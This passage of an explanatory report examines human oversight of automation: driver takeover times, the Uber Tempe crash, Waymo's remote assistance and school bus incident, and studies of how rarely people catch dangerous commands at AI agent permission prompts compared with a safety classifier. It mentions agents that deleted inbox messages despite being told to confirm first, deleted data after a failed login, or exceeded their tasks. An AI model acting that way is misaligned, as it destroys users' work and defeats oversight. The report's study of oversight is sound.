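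It is cheaper for the agent to consider the stakes before the probabilities. If an action is easy to undo, the possible loss is small and the agent needn't ask, however unsure it is. At the rate Anthropic measured, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take about four irreversible ones. Asking about all 500 would cost $2,500 a day, while asking about only those four would cost $20. Someone still has to identify those four, which is harder when one route delays a deletion and another carries out the same deletion immediately, as happened at Railway.

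## Can a person take over a machine in time?

A request for help is useful only if somebody can answer it well and in time. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation itself makes people worse at doing so. She was writing mainly about industrial plants in which a computer ran the process and a human operator stepped in when something went wrong. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who therefore gets the rare and difficult cases after long periods with little to do.

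Operators lose skill without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has spent a year watching a computer run the process may have become a novice again. But people usually take over because something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

An operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act within seconds doesn't have that knowledge. The automatic controller may also have hidden the problem. If a tank has a slow leak, the controller can keep the level steady by pumping faster, and the operator notices nothing until the pump can't keep up.

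Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happened. An alarm can do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. A traditional remedy is to have operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Neither prepares them for a fault that nobody has thought of. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

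### The last six seconds in Tempe

When the Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, it had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, on a route that the company's cars had already driven some 50,000 times. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car and its operator did. This timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

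| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", discarding her earlier positions at each switch | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Detects that a collision is imminent and holds off braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
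| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

Uber had built in the one-second pause because the software sometimes detected dangers that didn't exist, and it didn't want the car to brake hard for them. The company relied on the operator to take over during that second, but the car didn't alert her when the pause began. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference.

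The operator was streaming a video on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the decline in human attention when an automated system is usually right.

The NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, so the crash bears on Bainbridge's argument about the limits of attention, even though watching a video at the wheel is misconduct. A company that employs many people to watch cars that rarely make mistakes should expect some of those people to stop watching, and needs a design that allows for this.

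An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond, according to the NTSB. This would probably have been enough to prevent the crash or make it less severe. The margin was still narrow, because drivers in experiments need about that long to take over.

### How long does a takeover take?

A driver has to notice a takeover request, look up at the road, understand the situation, decide whether to brake or steer, and then move their hands and feet to the controls. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request, or from the moment a hazard appears, to the first input at the pedals or the wheel. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car covers 300 metres during a 10-second warning.

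Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one of the fast experiments, people only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, while in the slowest they had a 60-second countdown.

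To separate the causes, Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model. Their baseline is a driver who doesn't have to watch the road and is doing something visual, such as reading, with nothing in the hands. The car gives an audible request in an urgent situation, typically with no more than 8 seconds before a collision, and no other traffic affects the driver's choice. The model predicts these averages when one condition changes at a time:

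| Condition | Average takeover time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s | 65 m |
| Driver has to keep watching the road | 1.62 s | 49 m |
| Request also vibrates | 1.80 s | 54 m |
| Driver has to consider other traffic | 2.58 s | 77 m |
| Request makes no sound | 2.66 s | 80 m |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 s | 81 m |
| Situation is not urgent | 3.43 s | 103 m |

Drivers took over more slowly when they had more time to do it. They used the extra time to check the mirrors or adjust their seating position, so a slow takeover doesn't necessarily mean that the driver couldn't have been faster. In experiments that directly compared holding a phone or tablet with not holding one, holding one added 1.33 seconds to the takeover, or 40 metres at this speed. Age had no clear effect.

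Practice made a large difference, with people taking over a second faster the second time than the first. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so the published average takeover times are probably too low for a driver who hasn't had a request in months. The averages also leave out participants who never responded. On the other hand, only five of the studies used a real car, and people in a simulator may be in less of a hurry because they can't get hurt.

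Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes depend on the slowest drivers, not the average one. If 999 drivers take over in 2.7 seconds and one, who is asleep, takes 30, the average rises only to 2.73 seconds, but at that rate a thousand drivers would be asleep in a million takeovers. Earlier reviews suggested that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds and that 10 seems adequate, but Zhang and colleagues don't think their own data can establish a safe warning time.

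### A fast takeover can be a bad one

A fast takeover is not always a safe one, since a driver can grab the wheel within a second and then swerve into the next lane. In a 2013 simulator study, Gold and colleagues warned drivers either 5 or 7 seconds before they reached an obstacle. Drivers with the shorter warning reacted sooner, but they checked their surroundings less and braked harder.

*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found the same pattern. Shorter takeover times went with harsher braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Short takeover times are common in emergencies, where a harsh manoeuvre may be the only way out, so the emergency may cause both the quick takeover and the crash. The finding therefore doesn't mean that drivers should react more slowly.

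The two meta-analyses have conflicting results on urgency and traffic. The review of 51 studies links urgent requests to 36.7% longer takeover times, while Zhang and colleagues found shorter times in urgent situations. The review may be measuring how urgent the alarm sounds, and Zhang and colleagues how close the obstacle is. Traffic is associated with faster takeovers in the review but slower ones in Zhang and colleagues' model. Designers can be fairly confident that drivers need a request they can hear or feel, but they can't be confident about how alarming it should be.

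A driver who has taken the controls may not yet have full command of the car. In a simulator study published in 2014, Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steady their steering. The plant operators Bainbridge described solved this problem by arriving before they had to take control.

### What the rules require

SAE International, an engineering body, sorts automated driving into levels. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3, called conditional automation, the driver may do something else but has to take over on request. A level 4 car handles its own failures within a limited area or set of conditions, so it needs no driver on standby.

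The rules for one kind of level 3 system are in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It covers cars that keep their lane at up to 130 kilometres an hour on roads that have a barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. Its term for a takeover request is a "transition demand". In the version that took effect in January 2023, a takeover has these steps:

1. The car makes the request with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration, and continues to drive. It also switches off whatever the driver was watching on its own screens.
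2. Within 4 seconds, it makes the request more insistent and adds a vibration or a similar physical warning.
3. If the driver takes hold of the wheel, the car checks that the driver is attentive, for example by looking at the road or the mirrors, before it hands over. Deliberate steering or braking can also end the automation.
4. If the driver hasn't responded, the car begins to stop, no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It may start at once if it has a severe failure.

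The stop should normally be no harsher than 4 metres per second squared. A car that travels at speed $v$ until it starts to brake at that rate therefore covers a total distance of

$$d = 10v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 4}.$$

This distance is about 413 metres at 30 metres a second and 524 metres at 130 kilometres an hour. If the point where the car can no longer drive itself is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car has to issue the takeover request early enough to stop before that point. If the problem is unexpected, such as a load that has fallen off a lorry, the car has to issue the request as soon as it detects it.

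When a crash is imminent, the car has to brake by itself, as hard as it can if necessary, whether or not the driver responds. Uber's test car instead held off braking in an emergency so that a person could act.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available to take over. The car must have detected at least two signs of this, such as a blink or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 more seconds it makes a takeover request. A driver who fell asleep just after passing a check could therefore sleep for 55 seconds before the car begins to stop. At 130 kilometres an hour, the car would travel almost 2 kilometres in that time. It is still driving itself, so the delay is dangerous only if it meets something it can't handle.

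The car must also recognise every situation in which it has to hand over, and this requirement is harder to meet. If the car misses one, the driver gets no request to take over. The Waymos that drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026 had no driver on board, but a level 3 car that misread the cones in the same way wouldn't issue a takeover request either.

Few drivers have such a car. Mercedes-Benz received the first approval under the regulation in December 2021, for a system limited to 60 kilometres an hour. In January 2026, the press reported that the company would leave the system out of its revised S-Class because of low demand and high costs. China approved its first two level 3 models in December 2025, for limited use on particular roads in Beijing and Chongqing.

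On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as Regulation No. 185. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, submit to audits of how they manage safety, and keep reporting on performance once the cars are in use (UN News, 2026). This approach relies more on the manufacturer's evidence and less on a fixed number of seconds for a driver to take over.

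### Could the car give the driver a better chance?

The obvious improvement is to warn drivers earlier. Zhang and colleagues recommend sensors that detect problems further ahead and cars that send each other hazard warnings. These would help more than redesigning the alarm, since the choice between a sound and a vibration makes little difference to how fast people respond.

A car can't give its driver much warning of some hazards. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres a second detects a fallen load 120 metres ahead. If it brakes at once at 6 metres per second squared, it stops after 75 metres. If it hands over to a driver who is holding a phone and takes the average 2.71 seconds to respond, it travels 81 metres before the driver touches the brake. If the driver brakes at the same rate, the car hits the load at about 75 kilometres an hour. A takeover request is a poor response to a hazard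 this close, even if the driver is supposed to be paying attention.

Earlier warnings also produce more false alarms, because a car detects what lies 300 metres ahead less reliably than what lies 100 metres ahead. A driver who has had many false alarms may respond more slowly to the next warning.

Driver monitoring addresses the cases where nobody is ready at all. It would have detected that the operator in Tempe was looking away. A camera in her car recorded this, but nothing in the car acted on the recording. Monitoring is less useful when a driver is watching the road but thinking about something else. The UN rule also switches off only the car's own screens, so a driver's phone keeps playing. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not be allowed to hold devices if they might have to take over urgently.

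A car could also predict how long its driver would need to take over at that moment, and slow down or request the takeover earlier if that is too long. In 2018 Gold, Happee and Bengler built a predictive model from six simulator experiments. The available time, the amount of traffic and the driver's practice helped predict takeover times, while age and the task the driver was doing had only minor effects.

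Such models predict an average, but a safe handover depends on the slowest plausible response. Some robots use a method called conformal prediction to decide when to ask for help. For a car to use it to set a time that no more than one driver in 1,000 exceeds, it would need data from at least 999 comparable takeovers. The studies in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis had about 35 participants each, and they often didn't record whether a driver was drowsy, which is one of the most important things for the car to take into account.

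Training is the remedy closest to the one Bainbridge proposed. The one-second improvement from a single practice run is more than most alarm designs offer. An employer can easily require test operators to practice, but it is harder to require this of everyone who buys a car. Nobody has established how long the improvement lasts, and going by Bainbridge's argument, it would probably fade.

### Help from another city

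Driverless taxis have no one on board to take over, so their companies employ people to help remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these people don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. When a car's software is uncertain about something, it sends them a question and can use or reject their advice.

In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The median one-way delay was 150 milliseconds to agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. A question to an overseas agent and the reply therefore spend half a second in transit, during which a car moving at 15 metres a second travels 7.5 metres. The agent also has to look at the scene and think, which is likely to take much longer. This arrangement can work for a car that has stopped in front of something puzzling, but not for one about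 to hit something.

The agents also face a version of Bainbridge's problem. They don't follow a car's journey, so they can only start making sense of each scene when the question arrives.

The office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, criticises how little the industry discloses about such help. All seven companies it questioned in early 2026 refused to reveal how often their cars need assistance. Without that number, outsiders cannot judge whether one agent for 43 cars is enough. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents could handle 8,400 questions an hour, or 2.8 per car. That would be ample if each car needed help once a day, but inadequate if it needed help every ten minutes.

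Waymo was the only company of the seven with agents overseas. They make up half of its remote workforce and need a local driving licence, but not an American one. Markey's office considers this a risk because traffic rules differ between countries. It also objects to the longer delays, citing research which suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges, however, that nobody has established what delay is dangerous when agents only advise the car. Tesla's agents, by contrast, can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

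All seven companies gave assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. An incident in Austin, Texas, casts doubt on this.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. An empty Waymo was coming the other way. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed.

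The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by on the Waymo's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

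The Waymo initially did better than the human drivers around it. It correctly stopped, detected its own uncertainty and sent a person a clear question about the one fact that mattered. It made the illegal manoeuvre only after the person gave the wrong answer.

Neither distance nor delay convincingly explains the agent's wrong answer. Markey's office asks whether the agent held an American licence and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated information. The agent was in Michigan, where Waymo's typical delay is 150 milliseconds. The bus's stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so a delay that short can't explain why the agent answered "no" instead of "yes". The agent may have had a poor view of the bus or may have misjudged the scene. The NTSB had not yet determined the cause when it published its account in March.

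The incident also shows a weakness in Waymo's argument that its cars can reject advice. A car can reject an instruction to drive into a wall because it can detect the wall. But cars are most likely to ask for advice when they are unsure, which is also when they are least able to judge the reply. This car asked because it wasn't sure about the bus, so it had little basis for rejecting the reply.

Waymo could reduce the harm from wrong answers by treating the two possible mistakes differently. An agent who wrongly says that the signals are active makes an empty car wait for perhaps a minute, while one who wrongly says that they aren't may cause the car to hit a child. Waymo could therefore require two agents to agree that the signals are inactive before the car passes. If each agent wrongly said "No" once in 100 times and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 times.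 The actual benefit would be smaller because both agents would be looking at the same video.

The Austin school district had been reporting Waymos passing stopped school buses since the start of the school year, and in December Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars to update their software. Another Waymo passed a stopped school bus two days after the incident on East Oltorf Street.

### When is it dangerous to stop?

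If no person can help in time, a machine can try to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as being parked at the roadside. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars do this when they lose contact with remote assistance. Stopping this way is the strongest of the design solutions because it doesn't depend on anybody's attention, but it works only if there is a safe place to stop and the machine can still find it.

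Bainbridge argued in 1983 that a machine should shut a process down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap. But an aircraft in flight can't shut down, so somebody or something has to keep it stable. If a failure develops within seconds, no operator can respond in time, and the automatic response has to be reliable. If a reliable automatic response isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concluded that nobody should build the process.

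A car on a motorway can stop, but stopping can be dangerous because other traffic keeps moving. If a car stops in its lane just beyond the top of a hill, drivers behind might not see it until they are 100 metres away. A driver travelling at 30 metres a second who reacts in 2.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 150 metres to stop. For this reason, the United Nations allows lane-keeping systems to operate above 60 kilometres an hour only if they can change lanes during the stopping manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. If no safer place is within reach, the car may still stop in its own lane. A draft amendment to the new driverless rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs in May 2026, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with the more modest "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

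The attempt to reach a safe place can itself hurt someone. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, another car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the collision as an impact from the side and pulled over out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but it was the wrong response here because the taxi's software had not registered that she was underneath.

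Cautious decisions by individual cars can also block traffic when many cars in a fleet make them at once. On 20 December 2025 a power failure in San Francisco cut off about 130,000 customers and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm this. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that the replies came late, and some cars stood still at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service.

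The number of agents needed on an ordinary day is a poor guide to the number needed in a power failure. Suppose 600 cars request help at the same moment, 70 agents are free and each answer takes 30 seconds. The last car waits about four and a half minutes and may block a fire engine during that time. One car can safely wait at a dark signal on a quiet street, but it isn't safe for hundreds of cars to wait on the streets that emergency services need.

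Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power failures so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. Fewer requests for help keep the queue short for the cars that still need it. But the cars also have to be right more often, because no agent checks the crossings they make on their own.

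## Do people catch dangerous actions when an AI agent asks for approval?

An AI agent that wants to run a command can wait hours for a person's approval, whereas a car may need a person's help within two seconds. Permission prompts use that time to let the user review a proposed action, such as a shell command or a change to a file. The software around the agent carries out the action only if the user approves. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company's coding agent originally asked by default before running commands or modifying files.

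An approval prompt prevents harm only if the person who reads it recognises a dangerous action. In other respects the design favours safety, because the user sees the action before it has any effect, has no deadline, and can refuse with a keystroke. The software enforces the pause, so it doesn't depend on the agent's obedience, as a written instruction does. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her inbox.

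### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported a test of whether people catch dangerous actions when an AI agent asks for approval. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

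Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, a classifier that checks each action before it runs and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped only six of the 116 that auto mode missed. Having a tester review everything auto mode allowed would therefore have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If testers had caught the missed commands as often as the rest, they would have stopped about 16. The commands the classifier misses are probably harder for people to catch too, so a human reviewer adds little protection.

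A low catch rate also raises the level of risk at which asking is worthwhile. In the earlier example, where a question cost $5 and losing the disk cost $100,000, that level was 1 in 20,000 if the person caught every wrong deletion. It rises to about 1 in 2,700 if the person catches only 13.6% of them, and to 1 in 1,000 at 5%. A careless click costs much less than $5, but it also prevents very few wrong deletions.

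### Is the comparison fair?

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August. It has a commercial interest in the results because customers get more work out of an agent that doesn't stop to ask for approval.

The testers also weren't working on their own code. They would have lost nothing if a test environment had been destroyed, so they had less reason to read carefully than developers with their own work at risk. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful, and nobody has measured the net effect. That effect would have to be very large to reverse the result. Even if developers caught dangerous commands three times as often in their own projects, they would catch only 41%, less than half the share that auto mode blocked.

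The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain. Testers who click quickly through prompts reach the fiftieth one sooner, so the group tested late may have included more people who were careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to present the dangerous command.

The 89% is incomplete without a count of the harmless commands that auto mode would have blocked, because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that people tire of confirming things, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Anthropic itself recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems. This is compatible with its results, because people may pay far more attention to one important change than to a fiftieth prompt, but the study didn't test that.

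Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is much weaker evidence. It covered sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged, and a model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These percentages don't show which mode is safer per session, because the share of sessions flagged may differ between modes. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions. If the safety systems flag 100 manual sessions and six contain serious harm, the rate is 6%. If they flag 500 auto mode sessions and 12 contain serious harm, the rate is 2.4%, but auto mode has twice as many sessions with serious harm. Users also choose their mode, and may choose differently for risky work. The model may also have graded some sessions incorrectly.

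### What independent studies found

Two independent experiments from 2026 also measured how often people stopped the actions they should have stopped. Yan recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to judge an agent's requests in office tasks, using four different displays.

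| Study and display | People | Bad requests | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompt | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, every action needs approval | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequences shown | 20 | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

People did far better in the independent studies than in Anthropic's test, but the dangers were also far more common. People are more likely to miss rare things, even when they are looking for them. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Real work with an agent is closer to Anthropic's test, with one bad request among many good ones, so the independent studies' results probably overstate how well people protect themselves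 in practice.

Yan's bad requests were also milder than a dangerous command. They went beyond the task the user had set, but some looked helpful. Of the 34 people, 30 agreed when the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 12 let it read their private messages.

Even attentive people can approve dangerous actions, because an ordinary approval prompt often leaves out what they need to know. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send it. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, so even a careful reader has no reason to refuse. Adding the exact details of the action reduced unsafe approvals from 55% to 43%. Adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps reduced them to 33%.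 The rate was 24% when the same facts were arranged to show what the action would do, though this last improvement could be due to chance.

People took longer to decide with the fuller displays. The median decision took 33 seconds with the consequences shown and 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with the fuller displays, 86% compared with 92%.

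Uninformative prompts have contributed to damage outside experiments too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking them, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell them enough; some reports involved both. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

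Better displays don't always lead to better decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. The experiment had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

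Supervision did help in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), an experiment with web pages designed to manipulate visitors. People who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for the tricks in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. This is sensible for online shopping, where they can start again, but they lose some of the work they wanted the agent to do. Supervising also narrowed their attention and increased their mental workload.

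### Would it help to ask less often?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts. But by June 2026, 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which suggests that many don't want to review each action.

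The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Before the agent starts work, a plan describes what it intends to do in terms that relate to what the user wants. The rejection rate suggests that people read plans and have opinions about them. But users may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one.

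These figures are a reasonable argument for asking rarely and about larger decisions, but Yan's experiment shows that reducing prompts isn't enough. In one group, 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 11, but the group stopped only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% in the group that had to approve everything.

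People who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when the assistant asked. People without rules approved 40% of the same actions. Yan's experiment can't show why the approval rates differed, partly because the rules determined which prompts people saw. People in every group felt about equally in control, so their sense of control is a poor guide to how well they were protected.

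*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that approving a plan also can't catch a mistake in the details. The PocketOS agent's user would probably have approved its plan, because the agent decided on the deletion only after its login failed. A plan limits an agent only if the agent needs new approval before departing from it.

A sensible plan can make people less critical of the result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested several ways to summarise an agent's work and found that people spotted the fewest errors with a flowchart of the overall process. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably.

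The evidence therefore favours a combination: a person approves the plan, software checks every step, and the agent asks again only before the few irreversible actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends something similar. It says that people can't approve every action in long tasks and should instead decide at set points, chosen by risk and reversibility. Nobody has yet shown that people catch most dangers when they get only a few prompts a day. Anthropic's testers stopped only 17% of the dangerous actions that came early in a session, although nothing told them that those prompts deserved more attention.

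### Do people get better at supervising with experience?

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

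One interpretation is that experienced users supervise more efficiently, ignoring harmless commands and stepping in when something looks wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* presents the results this way. Those results do show that experienced users haven't stopped supervising altogether.

The other interpretation is that users become complacent. A user who is asked to approve each action can object by refusing, and rarely needs to interrupt. After turning off the prompts, the user can object only by interrupting, so some of the increase in interruptions may be the same objections made in a different way. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also notes that experienced users may set more ambitious tasks, which could give them more to correct. Anthropic says some experienced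 users may just be changing a default setting they never liked.

The study doesn't report how many harmful actions occurred or what share each group stopped, which researchers would need to know to decide between these explanations. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring this by planting errors in a coding agent's code. The 36 participants used the agent for six short tasks, two of which included an error that the available checks didn't detect.

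The participants fixed 28 of these 71 hidden errors, or 39%. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than the rest. In 79% of the cases where participants failed to fix the error, they rated their confidence that the code was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5. They fixed half of the hidden errors that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These last groups are small, but the result suggests that a single success can make people relax.

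This supports the complacency explanation for hidden mistakes, though the participants were reviewing finished code rather than approving commands. Experienced users may well be good at noticing when an agent is pursuing the wrong idea, because that takes minutes to unfold and is easy to see. They have much less chance of interrupting a single bad command, such as the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

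*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission prompts. Nearly half said they read the prompts carefully, a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. About 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. Anthropic's testers showed little sign of such care, and people may describe their own habits too favourably.

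Long before language models, psychologists found this pattern in people using decision aids, which are systems that advise a person who makes the final choice. In 1999 Skitka and colleagues put students in a simulated cockpit with accurate instruments. Some also had a computer that usually alerted them to important events. When the computer did not alert them to an event, they missed it 41% of the time, even though the instruments showed it. Students without the computer missed the same events only 3% of the time.

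Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that both experts and novices over-rely on automation, and that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent it. Over-reliance can get worse as an agent becomes more reliable, because users who see fewer mistakes have less reason to keep checking. They may then catch a smaller share of the mistakes, although the total harm can still fall if mistakes become rare enough.

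### What does the law require of the reviewer?

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware that they might rely on it too much, override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

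These duties don't apply yet, because a regulation adopted in 2026 postponed their start from August of that year. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III now have until 2 December 2027, and that the oversight duty hasn't changed. High-risk AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, has until August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that lawmakers mainly gave themselves more time.

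Even then, many permission prompts will fall outside these rules. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the Act, but one that maintains a car rental company's software generally isn't.

For systems that the Act does cover, a reviewer who only has an "approve" button is probably not enough. The Act requires effective oversight, and a reviewer who misses 86% of dangerous actions is hard to call effective. But the Act sets no minimum catch rate, and Anthropic's testers weren't trained recruiters or loan officers reviewing decisions in their own field. So although the study shows that a company can't assume its reviewers are adequate, it can't show that a particular company's reviewers are inadequate.

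Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, criticise rules of this kind for assuming that oversight is feasible without examining what it involves. The 17 experienced developers they interviewed aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for example by treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The Act also requires overseers to stay aware of over-reliance, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions don't prevent it.

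A company could measure how good its reviewers are. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats the quality of oversight as something to test, and Anthropic's study offers a simple method of inserting fake dangerous requests into real work and counting how many the reviewers refuse. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, sometimes adding the image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag. By the rule of three, if a reviewer refuses 60 fake requests in a row, we can be 95% confident that their miss rate is below about 5% for requests of that kind. The fakes also make dangerous requests less rare, which gives reviewers a reason to keep reading.

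## Will a learning system let itself be interrupted?

A reviewer who catches a dangerous action prevents harm only if the machine then stops. A machine that learns from experience also learns from being interrupted, which can change what it does later. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot.

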